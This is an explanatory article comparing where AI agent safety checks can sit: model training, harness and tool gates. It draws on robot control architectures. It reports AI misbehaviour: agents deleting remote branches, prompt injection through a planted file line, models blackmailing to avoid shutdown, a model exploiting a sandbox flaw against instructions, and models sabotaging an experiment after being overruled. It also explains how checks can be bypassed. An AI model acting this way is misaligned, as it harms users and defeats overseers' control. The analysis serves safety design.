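# Which layer of an AI agent should carry responsibility for safety: the model, the harness, or gates on its tools

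## The parts of an AI agent and where a safety rule can sit

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, in a loop, until it finishes a task. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can run commands on a computer, edit files, send email or pay an invoice, so its errors change things outside the conversation. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which asked companies and researchers how to secure such systems and singled out the risks that arise when a model's outputs control ordinary software.

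A rule against a dangerous action can go into the model's training, the software that runs the model, or a check outside both. Each option has defenders among the people who build agents, and so does spreading the work across all three.

### The loop and its four parts

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at what happened and revises the plan, repeating this until it has finished or has to ask a person something. The same account names four components of an agent.

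The model is the trained network, and its training shapes both what it knows and how it behaves. The harness is the software around it. Anthropic describes the harness here as the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, but in a submission to NIST a month earlier, Anthropic (2026) described it more broadly as the software that manages prompts, formats tool calls, carries context from one turn to the next and runs the loop itself. Engineers generally use the word in the broader sense, and some say "scaffold" or "orchestration layer" for the same thing. Tools are the services the model can use, such as a calendar, an expense system or a command line. The environment is where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The same agent can reach different data, with different stakes, on a laptop inside a company network than on somebody's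 phone.

The most important technical fact for deciding where to put a safety rule is that the model never runs anything itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the inputs each accepts. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Other code then performs the requested operation and sends the model the result along with the conversation so far. This repeats as long as the model's replies end in tool calls. A check can therefore always sit between the request and its effect.

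Control of the gap between the model's request and the operation varies by tool. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers carry out the operation. The customer's software usually receives the result only afterward, when a check there can no longer stop the operation.

### A request to clean up old branches

A case from Anthropic's incident log shows how the parts fit together. Many programmers record versions of their code with a program called Git, in which a branch is a named line of work. Programmers have branches on their own machines, and a shared server holds the ones the whole team works from. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern to match the ones it takes to be old, and issues a command to delete them.

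The harness adds the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session, and sends both to the model with the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to list the branches. The harness runs the command and sends back the names. The model then replies with a call to delete every branch whose name fits the pattern. If nothing in the harness stops that call, Git sends the user's credential to the server, which checks that account's permissions and deletes the branches for everyone.

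Nobody attacked the system here, and every component worked. But the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's list of real incidents includes one in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

The earliest place the team could put a rule against this is training. Anthropic puts Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. A model with that disposition would ask "on your machine or on the server?" instead of issuing the delete call.

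The system prompt is the easiest place to put a safety rule. Someone writes "never delete branches on the server without confirmation" and the model receives the sentence with the rest of its input, but it may not follow the rule. Anthropic states in the Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

Further along, a second model, called a reviewing classifier, can compare the proposed call with what the user asked for and block the deletion before it runs.

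A safety rule can also sit on the server as a gate, which is a check outside the agent's own process that a tool call must pass before it takes effect. Code-hosting services have had gates on deletion since long before there were agents. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a "Restrict deletions" rule that lets only users with bypass permission delete matching branches. Git itself has a cruder switch, which Krüger (2008) wrote to make a server refuse deletions. According to the Git manual, when the switch is on, no user can delete a branch remotely, and anyone who needs to delete one must remove files on the server by hand.

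The last place a safety rule can sit is the credential the agent uses. Microsoft's documentation for its code hosting lists separate permissions for adding commits to a branch and deleting the branch. An agent whose account has only the first can work on the code, but its delete requests will fail. The GitHub rule also depends on credentials, because an agent that uses the login of an administrator with the bypass permission can bypass the rule too.

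These placements can't all enforce the same rule. The team probably wants to block deletions on the server unless the user intended them. Git's switch can only block all deletions there, including cleanup that somebody wanted. With a trained disposition or a classifier, the team can at least try to allow intended deletions.

### Where a check sits and how it decides

Arguments about agent safety often confuse where a check sits with what kind of decision it makes. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict for the same request, policy and state. A probabilistic check, usually a model, is right only at some measured rate. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

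| Safeguard against the deletion | Where it sits | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training to pause and ask | Model | Probabilistically |
| Instruction in the system prompt | Harness supplies it, model applies it | Probabilistically |
| Rule that blocks commands by their text | Harness | Deterministically |
| Reviewing classifier | At the tool call | Probabilistically |
| Server rule against deletions | Outside the agent | Deterministically |
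| Credential without the right to delete | Account, which the server checks | Deterministically |

The two questions are easy to merge because the safeguards nearest the model are mostly probabilistic and those furthest from it are mostly deterministic. The chip company NVIDIA builds its whole scheme on that pattern. Its *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* groups prompts, model safeguards and harness logic as "behavioral controls", which influence what an agent tries, and contrasts them with "infrastructure controls", which determine what it can do.

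The two middle rows of the table fit this scheme badly. A reviewing classifier sits at the tool boundary, where a gate would go, but it decides by probability. Anthropic found that its own classifier missed 17 percent of a small set of real overeager actions. A text rule in the harness sits close to the model but returns the same result every time. Even a single point in the harness can hold either kind of check. Claude Code has hooks, which are slots where an organisation can attach its own check, and Anthropic offers them for both fixed rules and a Claude model's judgment. The harness can also rank the two. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still checks a call against the list of forbidden commands even if a hook approves it.

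Being deterministic does not make a check correct. NVIDIA concedes that the policy behind an infrastructure control "can still be wrong". Git's switch treats a branch abandoned two years ago the same as one that ships tomorrow. A check may also be perfectly repeatable but cover less than its author supposes. Anthropic warns that a rule on a command's text covers the form in which the agent usually writes the command, and is not a security boundary around the program.

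It also matters which software enforces a rule. According to a University of Vermont guide on configuring Claude Code, the tool's permission rules run inside the Claude Code process, whereas the operating system enforces the limits of its sandbox, an isolated place to run code with restricted files and network access. Both are deterministic, but only the sandbox stays in force if something goes wrong with the Claude Code process.

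### Three sources of harm

The delete call could reach the server for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside.

Misuse includes both malicious and careless requests. A user might ask the agent to delete a rival team's branches, or to skip a check they find annoying.

Misbehaviour means that the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for, as in the branch case as Anthropic tells it. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds: overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve; honest mistakes, where it misjudges the blast radius (the most damage its access would let it do); and misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic argued that the agency's frameworks cover outside attackers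 and people who misuse a system, but have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. One of its examples is an agent told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user meant the emails that met both conditions, but the agent deleted those that met either.

Better models will not necessarily shrink this category. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions. NVIDIA cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, all from within a few weeks of summer 2026, of agents going beyond their intended limits. Those agents were running with reduced model safeguards, so the reports provide little evidence of how often an ordinary deployment goes wrong.

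The main outside attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. Suppose a text file in the code repository contains a line telling any AI that reads it that the release branches are obsolete and should be deleted. The agent opens the file during its cleanup. The model receives the line in the same stream of text as the user's request and may act on it. Anthropic calls this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes through a web page, a document or a tool's output and the user never sees it. Anthropic says the agent has no reliable way to tell such an instruction from legitimate content.

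Conventional software can keep its instructions apart from the data it processes. A word processor, for example, does not carry out the orders in a letter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI search company Perplexity, say that agents change the core assumptions about that separation. The difficulty therefore goes beyond careless engineering. Tools also raise the stakes, because they can let a manipulated agent delete the branches, whereas a manipulated chatbot only gives a bad answer.

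A server that refuses all deletions refuses them from any of the three sources, but a classifier that compares the call with the user's wishes is less effective when the user is the source, because the call then matches those wishes.

### Three meanings of responsibility

Saying that a layer "carries responsibility" for the branches can mean that it enforces the safety rule by stopping the delete call.

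Carrying responsibility can also mean that the safety argument relies on the layer. A company that gives an agent access to its code should be able to explain why its branches are safe, and the responsible layer is the one that explanation depends on. Suppose a classifier stops nine out of ten bad deletions, and the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete anything. The classifier does most of the blocking, but the server would still refuse all ten deletions without it, whereas one would get through if the credential allowed deletion. The safety argument therefore relies on the credential's limit, even though only one in ten bad deletions reaches it.

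Answerability is a third, separate matter, because a person or a firm has to explain the loss, repair it and perhaps pay for it. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves the reviewing classifier on for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he tells Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*. Kunsman answers for the result even when the classifier does the enforcing, however the law and the contracts eventually treat that arrangement.

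Those who favour the model hold that the safety rule belongs in training, because a model with good judgment never proposes a bad deletion. Those who favour the harness would put the rule in the software that runs the loop, because every action passes through that software and the operator can inspect and change it. Those who favour gates would leave the final decision to a check that the agent cannot influence, which NVIDIA summarises as "Above proposes; below decides." Others would divide responsibility because they think no single layer is enough. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a plan's fit with the user's intent, the state of the world, and the physical execution each become checkable at a different time, so each layer must assume what the previous one guarantees.

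Hardly anyone holds any of the first three positions in pure form. NVIDIA says guidance from the harness is also necessary, though not authoritative. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, treats both the model and the harness as sources of new risk and recommends deterministic controls alongside other kinds. All four camps would welcome a model that asks before it deletes. They disagree mostly about whether to rely on that behavior, and so whether a company may tell its customers that the branches are safe because the model asks.

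## How robot builders argued over which layer should win

When two layers of a machine send conflicting movement commands, only one can drive the motors. NVIDIA's rule for AI agents, "Above proposes; below decides", gives the lower layer final control. Robot builders began arguing over the same choice in the mid-1980s, and their first influential layered design gave final control to the upper layer.

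### Planning first, acting afterwards

Until about 1985, most researchers split a robot's control system into three parts, a scheme they called sense-plan-act. As Gat describes it in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a sensing system turned raw readings, usually from sonar or a camera, into a model of the world. A planner used that model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried it out. Information flowed only in that order. Researchers thought executing a plan was easy, like running a computer program that somebody had already written, so they put nearly all their effort into planning and world modelling.

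The scheme had no separate place for a safety rule. A robot avoided a chair only if the sensing system had put the chair in its model of the world and the planner had drawn a path around it.

Planning and modelling turned out to be very hard and slow. Suppose a robot looks down a corridor, spends some minutes working out a path and then sets off. If somebody has since put a box in its path, the robot will drive into it, because nothing in the execution system checks for obstacles. Even when nothing else in the room moves, a wheel can slip and cut a turn short, and the robot then performs every later step from the wrong position. Gat, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls this "running researcher syndrome", because safety depended on somebody chasing the robot and pressing its emergency stop button.

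Weak computers are only part of the explanation. In a later paper, *Intelligence without reason*, Rodney Brooks of MIT looks back at the best-known robots of the older kind: Shakey in California, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. All three relied on computers kept off the robot, so they could use the largest machines available. They also worked in surroundings that hardly changed, which spared them the worst of the problem.

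### Brooks's stack of behaviours

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, built a robot's control system as a stack of layers that all run at the same time, instead of a chain of stages. The bottom layer is a complete control system, from sensors to motors, and each layer above it adds another kind of behaviour. Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture because higher layers subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

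The design follows a list of eight "levels of competence". At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, moving or still. At level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Level 3 adds maps and planned routes, and level 4 adds the ability to notice changes in the surroundings. At level 5 the robot reasons about particular objects, at level 6 it makes plans to change the world, and at level 7 it predicts how objects will behave and adjusts its plans. Each level includes the ones below it, so a robot that explores is still supposed to avoid hitting things.

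Brooks built the layers in the same order. The builder gets level 0 working as a complete robot, debugs it thoroughly and never changes it again. The next layer can read signals inside level 0 and insert its own, while level 0 keeps running and receives no signal that this is happening. Brooks (1985) showed the design only in simulation, in a laboratory memo with the same title that was the first version of the work. A few months later, levels 0 and 1 were running on a real robot and level 2 was partly finished.

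The layers consist of small modules that pass messages along wires and share no memory. A higher layer can intervene in two ways. In inhibition, it sends a signal to a module's output that blocks outgoing messages for a set time, and those messages are lost. In suppression, it sends a signal to a module's input that replaces the usual incoming messages for a set time.

On the real robot, Level 0, the layer that could be overridden, kept the machine away from obstacles. Twelve sonars supplied a map of the obstacles around it. A module called Collide sent a halt signal if the map showed something directly ahead. Another module treated each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away and added the forces together, and a module called Runaway made the robot turn whenever the total was significant. With only this layer running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something came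 near. Two people could herd it through a doorway.

Level 1 added two modules. One picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The other, Avoid, combined that heading with the forces from level 0, which kept the robot going roughly the right way while steering it around obvious obstacles. Avoid's command then suppressed Runaway's. At level 2, a route-following module sent its own headings to Avoid, and these suppressed the random ones.

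The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything. Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly", and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might still cause a collision. Gat recalls subsumption robots "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while the older sense-plan-act machines were still computing their plans.

Brooks also argued that the stack would be robust because a higher layer can override a lower one only by actively sending replacement signals. If the higher layer crashes or takes too long, no replacement arrives, and the lower layer's command goes through as before. The robot becomes less capable but still behaves sensibly, because the builder has already debugged the layer now controlling it.

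Animals seem to have similar layers. *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems* (Prescott and Redgrave, 1996) compares Brooks's design with the rat's defences. The spinal cord and brainstem produce simple reflexes such as pulling a limb away from something painful. Above them, the midbrain organises freezing, fleeing or attacking, depending on how far away the threat is. Damage to higher parts of the brain often leaves the lower abilities intact, much as Brooks intended for his robot. In the rat, too, the higher parts can suppress the lower ones.

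### What happens when the upper layer is wrong

The robustness argument covers an upper layer that sends nothing, but not one that sends a bad command on time, because a suppressing signal takes effect when it arrives, whatever it contains. Brooks put collision avoidance at the bottom of the stack, where every later layer can in principle override it. That makes it a good fallback when the rest of the system is silent, but a safety rule has to hold even when the rest of the system is active and mistaken.

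The actual robot's wiring was less worrying than the general principle. Avoid replaced Runaway's order to turn away, but it also took obstacles into account, usually earlier. Brooks describes no wire that suppressed Collide's halt signal. An obstacle could even keep the robot from reaching its planned goal. In one recurring situation, a sonar error led the robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. As it approached, the push of the wall nearly matched the pull of the goal, Avoid stopped issuing headings, and the robot stood still until another module detected that it was idle and began a new search.

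A careful builder chose this wiring, though, and the architecture didn't require it. Someone adding level 5 could have run a suppressing wire to the halt line. Gat points out that subsumption includes a recommended method of layering but no mechanism to enforce it.

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried the architecture and reported their experience in 1991, in a passage that Gat quotes at length. They complained mainly that the layers were not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so an engineer cannot design them independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller. Brooks had presented it as an advantage that the bottom layer need never change. By Hartley and Pipitone's account, that layer was also very hard to change, which is a drawback because it prevents collisions.

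They also objected to the ranking itself. They found that calling one behaviour "higher" than another was sometimes artificial, and wrote, "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Gat observes that this undermines overriding from above, the only mechanism subsumption has for combining behaviours. Engineers later built systems with the opposite priority, called runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted controller takes over when a complex one nears a limit.

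### Advice instead of override

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back. Jonathan Connell's report on it, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 behaviours running on 24 processors. These behaviours found cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm and steered home with a compass and proximity sensors. Gat calls Herbert's abilities impressive but the robot "very unreliable", and knows of no record of it completing a retrieval without a flaw.

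Engineers at Gat's own laboratory wanted small rovers for other planets. Gat, Desai and colleagues (1994) explain in *Behavior control for robotic exploration of planetary surfaces* that the round-trip signal time makes direct remote control impossible there. In the summer of 1989 the laboratory finished Tooth, a machine 30 centimetres long with two tiny processors, each with about 2,000 bytes of memory. Tooth searched for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later an outdoor robot, Rocky III, did a similar job using the same method of control.

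In both robots, the upper layers supplied the lower layers with input, which Gat also calls advice, rather than replacing their results. For example, the upper layer might locate a cup to the left when a table leg stands in the way. Under suppression, the order "turn left" replaces whatever the lower layer had computed, and the robot hits the table unless the upper layer has checked for obstacles itself. Under the advice scheme, the lower layer combines "left" with its own sensor readings to work out the motor command. Its obstacle check always applies because it always produces the final command. Brooks's robot already did this in part, since Avoid adjusted the level 2 headings to steer around obstacles before they reached the motors.

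Tooth and Rocky III ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their record was better than Herbert's, but the comparison is an uneven test of advice against suppression. Gat concedes that Herbert was much more ambitious, because it had to pick out cans with a laser-based vision system, whereas Tooth had simple sensors and an easier target. Nobody ran the same robot on the same task under both schemes. The trials show that a lower layer can keep control of the final command without making the robot useless, at least on simple tasks.

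Tooth and Rocky III also had a serious drawback, because an engineer had to rewrite either robot's control program to give it a new task.

### Gat's three layers

At about the same time, three groups working more or less independently arrived at the same solution. They put a planner back on top of a reactive robot and added a layer between them to connect the two. Gat calls the reactive layer the controller, the middle layer the sequencer and the planner the deliberator.

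The controller runs tight feedback loops between sensors and motors. It holds a library of simple behaviours, such as following a wall or moving through a doorway. The sequencer selects which behaviour to run, sets its parameters and responds to unexpected outcomes. The deliberator does slow work, such as searching for a route, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before it finishes. In one version of the architecture, the deliberator gives the sequencer plans to carry out. In Gat's own version, the sequencer decides when to plan and calls on the deliberator, the most sophisticated part of the robot, to do it.

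Gat explains why there are exactly three layers in terms of internal state, the information a robot stores about the world. Sense-plan-act robots failed because they acted on stored models and plans that no longer matched the room. Brooks's remedy was to store as little as possible and keep checking the sensors, but sensors fail too. A smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot so that the wall seems to vanish, and a robot that doesn't remember detecting the wall a moment ago may drive into it.

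The three layers separate these risks. The controller stores almost nothing, and anything it does store should expire after a short, fixed time so that errors cannot last. The sequencer keeps a record of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. The deliberator handles predictions about the future, which are the most likely to be wrong. The controller, which is the layer closest to the motors, therefore depends least on information that may be out of date.

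Gat also requires the controller to "fail cognizantly". Gat argues that an algorithm that never fails is impossible on a real robot, but that one can write algorithms that detect their own failures, so that the sequencer or deliberator can recover. Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, applied this idea when following walls. It rejected sonar readings that suddenly placed the wall much farther away and steered by its last good heading. If it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped.

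Alfred also had a short safety routine that always ran, whatever the other layers were doing. It stopped the robot if an obstacle was very close ahead and slowed it at once if the obstacle was slightly farther off. The robot could speed up again only after a run of clear readings, so a few false "all clear" readings from a shiny wall did little harm.

The routine's simplicity limited it. When an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller could stop the robot but had no information for choosing which way to turn, so it left that choice to the sequencer. Stopping was also not always safe. After a collision, holding still would have kept the motors under strain, so Gat wrote a rule that made the robot back up. The rule belonged in the sequencer by Gat's own principles, but Gat put it in the controller because it had to act fast.

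Alfred came second in one event, escaping from a cluttered office, and was the only robot to complete the other, a delivery in a maze. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. These results are evidence that the architecture is practical, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because a contest rewards finishing the course and Gat reports no collision rates. Gat presents the three layers as a summary of what had worked on robots so far and doesn't claim to derive them from any theory.

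### How far the comparison carries over to AI agents

In an AI agent, the model does the deliberator's job: it reasons about a goal and proposes a step. It also does much of the sequencer's job, because it picks each step after reading the result of the last one. The harness does the rest of that job by carrying the record of past steps from one turn to the next. The nearest equivalent of the controller is whatever finally performs or refuses the step, such as a sandbox or a server with a rule against deletions.

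Some of the robot builders' lessons still apply to AI agents. Unlike a pure sense-plan-act machine, an agent checks its results after every step, but it can still act on stale information. In the branch cleanup, if a colleague adds work to an old branch after the agent lists it but before the agent deletes it, the agent deletes work it has never seen. A check on the server could catch the change because the server holds the branch's current state. A robot's controller could detect a box that was missing from the plan for the same reason.

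The difference between override and advice also applies to AI agents. The instruction "never delete branches on the server" in a system prompt is advice, because the model still produces the final request. A rule on the server is an override, because the server takes the model's request as input and determines what happens. Hartley and Pipitone's warning about modularity applies particularly to the harness. If a safety check depends on exactly how one model writes its commands, changing the model may mean redesigning the check.

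The comparison with robots starts to weaken when it comes to speed. Robots needed a simple bottom layer largely because planners were too slow for a moving world. Gat says outright that with a fast enough planner, or a slow enough environment, the controller could contain the planner. A software agent's harness can usually hold a request to delete a branch for a minute while a second model or a person reviews it, so the bottom check doesn't need to be simple for speed. Robots that run on language models still face time pressure, but for most software agents the case for a simple gate has to rest on other grounds, such as how hard the gate is to influence or how easily an engineer can verify it.

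A larger difference between robots and software agents is the information available to the bottom layer. Level 0 of Brooks's robot took its readings from the sonars, so it could detect a wall even if the route plan was wrong. A software gate usually receives only the tool call, though some gates can look up more. A server, for example, can check who is making a request and which branch it affects. But the danger to a robot depended mostly on its distance from an object, which sonar can measure, whereas a deletion may be harmful only because the user didn't want it, and no sensor on the server measures what the user wants.

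Brooks's robot also had few ways to act. Every movement passed through two modules, one for turning and one for going forward, so a halt signal there was enough. An agent with a command line may have several programs that can delete the same branch. Anthropic warns that a rule on a command's text covers only the usual form of the command, a problem that never arose for Collide. Before a gate can do the controller's job, someone has to make sure that every route to the action passes through it.

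The robot builders also never had to worry that the planner would look for ways around the layer below. Alfred's deliberator searched for paths through a map of a maze. The rule that stopped the robot near obstacles was not on the map, so the search could not plan around it. A language model, by contrast, can read the error message that a gate returns, work out what caused it and try something else. It may do so because it is persistent about finishing the task, or because of a prompt injection. Tooth's lower layer worked reliably beneath an upper layer that was sometimes wrong about the world, but neither Tooth nor any of the other robots had a planner that was trying to defeat the lower layer.

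## The case for training safety into the model

Developers of language models have to worry about what the planner will attempt, which early robot builders did not. They try to train the model to be less likely to propose a harmful action in the first place, before there is anything for the harness or a gate to check.

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to any input, rather than adding written rules. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's responses and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

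A developer can still start from a written rule, such as "ask before deleting branches on the server". The developer puts the rule in the system prompt, collects the model's careful replies to hundreds of cleanup requests, removes the rule from the transcripts and fine-tunes the model on them. Afterwards the model tends to ask even when the prompt doesn't tell it to. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes this method on a larger scale. OpenAI inserts the relevant part of a written safety specification into the prompt, has the model reason about it before answering, and then removes the specification from the training data. The trained model can recall the specification and reason from it without having it in the prompt.

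### Training Claude on a constitution

Anthropic's equivalent of the specification is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document about Claude's character and conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company trains its models on this document and why it changed its methods. In tests from 2025, models from across the industry, including Claude 4, sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think that when the model faced a situation this training didn't cover, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

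In the new training, Anthropic first has a model write documents about the constitution, along with stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains the AI's reasons. Claude trains on these as it does on ordinary text, before it learns to hold conversations. In one experiment, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

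The next kind of training data is conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafts the user's question from a section of the constitution and improves it. It then writes an answer and rewrites that answer using the relevant section. The last step matters most. Models trained on the finished conversations misbehaved in about 1 percent of the test dilemmas, compared with 19 percent when the researchers skipped that step.

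Reinforcement learning follows, using harmful requests in a variety of settings. Anthropic added descriptions of tools that were no help with the requests to these exercises. Models trained this way improved faster on the agent tests than models trained on plain chat.

Training on reasons carried over better than training on examples of good conduct alone. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the test, each showing an assistant that passed up the unethical option. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking through its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on the advice conversations matched the best result from these dilemmas with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

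Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training exercises that reward cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misbehaviour tests, but those tests cover a limited set of situations, and Anthropic's audits cannot rule out others in which Claude would do something catastrophic on its own.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A model with good values still needs a way to decide whose instructions take priority. The agent cleaning up branches reads the operator's system prompt, the user's request and the contents of the repository's files all as text. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by messages from the application developer, then those from the user, and finally the results of tool calls.

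*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the ranking exactly. The definition starts with every possible response and keeps only those that satisfy the highest-ranking source. Each lower source then narrows the set in turn, but a source is ignored if none of the remaining responses satisfy it. In symbols, if B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set of responses that satisfy the next source, the new set is B ∩ C, or B if that intersection is empty.

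Suppose the system prompt forbids deletions on the server and the user asks for a cleanup. The agent may then delete files only on the user's own machine. If a line hidden in a file orders it to delete the release branches from the server, the model should ignore that line, because none of the remaining responses would satisfy it. But the formula only settles conflicts. If the system prompt doesn't mention the server, the hidden line may be compatible with "clean up old branches", and the formula taken literally would allow the model to follow it.

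To train a model to follow the ranking, OpenAI prepares simple tasks. Each has an instruction from a high-ranking source, such as "never reveal this PIN", a blank for a message from a lower-ranking source, and a short program that checks the answer. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure shows trouble with the conflicting instructions rather than with the task itself. A second model, without safety training, fills the blank with a message meant to make the model in training disobey, which it can test and revise a limited number of times. The model in training answers the final version repeatedly, the program scores the answers, and OpenAI adjusts the weights. As the model improves, the attacking model has to find messages that are harder to resist.

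A model could get a perfect score on such tasks by refusing every request that mentions a PIN. Guo and colleagues therefore included allowed requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. Without those tasks, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests was 61 percent instead of 77.

After the training, GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resolved 94 percent of conflicts correctly across 16 tests, up from 84 percent. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. People who could keep refining their attacks still sometimes succeeded. The model also became slightly worse as a conversational assistant, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 71 to 66 percent.

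A sentence in the system prompt is a poor substitute for this training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a benchmark on which stating the ranking in the prompt helped little, and concludes from earlier work that models rarely follow a ranking robustly without extra training. The harness can label the source of each piece of text, but the model still has to act on the label. Four labels may also be too few. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods fix the ranks at training time, but an agent may load instruction files from both its own developer and strangers, which those ranks don't distinguish.

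### What a trained disposition adds

Supporters of the model layer argue mainly that a well-trained model can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. When Anthropic published the constitution, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for what the company wants to use good judgment in new situations, instead of "mechanically" following rules. In the branch request, for example, a model that understands why people mind losing work may hesitate over a deletion command that nobody thought to forbid. The advice experiment supports this argument fairly directly, because practice at advising people improved the model's own conduct when it had tools.

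A trained disposition can also carry over when the model is used in a different harness. If the team switches to another company's coding tool, it loses its hooks and lists of forbidden commands, but the model may keep its habit of asking. This can't be taken for granted, since Claude 4's good behaviour in chat didn't carry over to work with tools. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, accordingly treats safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and environment. Trained habits carry over best to settings that resemble the training. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a model to use no more access than a task needs. The model did this on familiar kinds of interface even without a reminder in the prompt, but it needed the reminder on unfamiliar ones.

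Trained judgment can also make an agent stop and ask, which a list of forbidden commands can't do. Claude's constitution favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic found that in real use, Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic offers this as a sign of what training Claude to pause achieves, but the evidence is modest because it compares complex tasks with simple ones, not a model that had the training with one that didn't, and complex tasks give any agent more to ask about. The higher rate also doesn't show that Claude asked at the right moments, since an agent that asks about file names and then deletes the release branches without asking would still count as having checked in.

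The last part of the case concerns capable, persistent agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but a public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted them on GitHub. Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, the company's should have taken priority over the benchmark's.

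The sandbox had the same weakness when the earlier models ran in it, but they didn't find it, partly because they gave up sooner. So some of the safety that OpenAI might have credited to the sandbox came from the models' behaviour, and it disappeared when the company trained a more persistent model. People who favour the model layer can fairly conclude that a sandbox is easier to rely on when the agent inside it isn't searching for weaknesses.

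OpenAI paused the model and made two changes before restoring access. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Because OpenAI changed the training and the monitoring together, we can't tell how much the training alone would have done.

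### A tendency is not a limit

Training changes how a model tends to behave but doesn't remove its ability to misbehave. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of dilemmas, and the rate holds outside the laboratory, an agent that faces a thousand dilemmas will misbehave about ten times. If the misbehaviour were deleting a branch, a credential without permission to delete branches would block it every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that, with model-level defences alone, whether an action is authorised depends on how the model interprets its instructions.

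Recent tests found that models can behave very differently in the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve frontier models through 20 runs each in a simulated AI laboratory, where the model had objected to an experiment and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, and the other ten models never did. Open defiance was common, however. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team about it in 13 runs, while its successor, Opus 4.7, did so in two.

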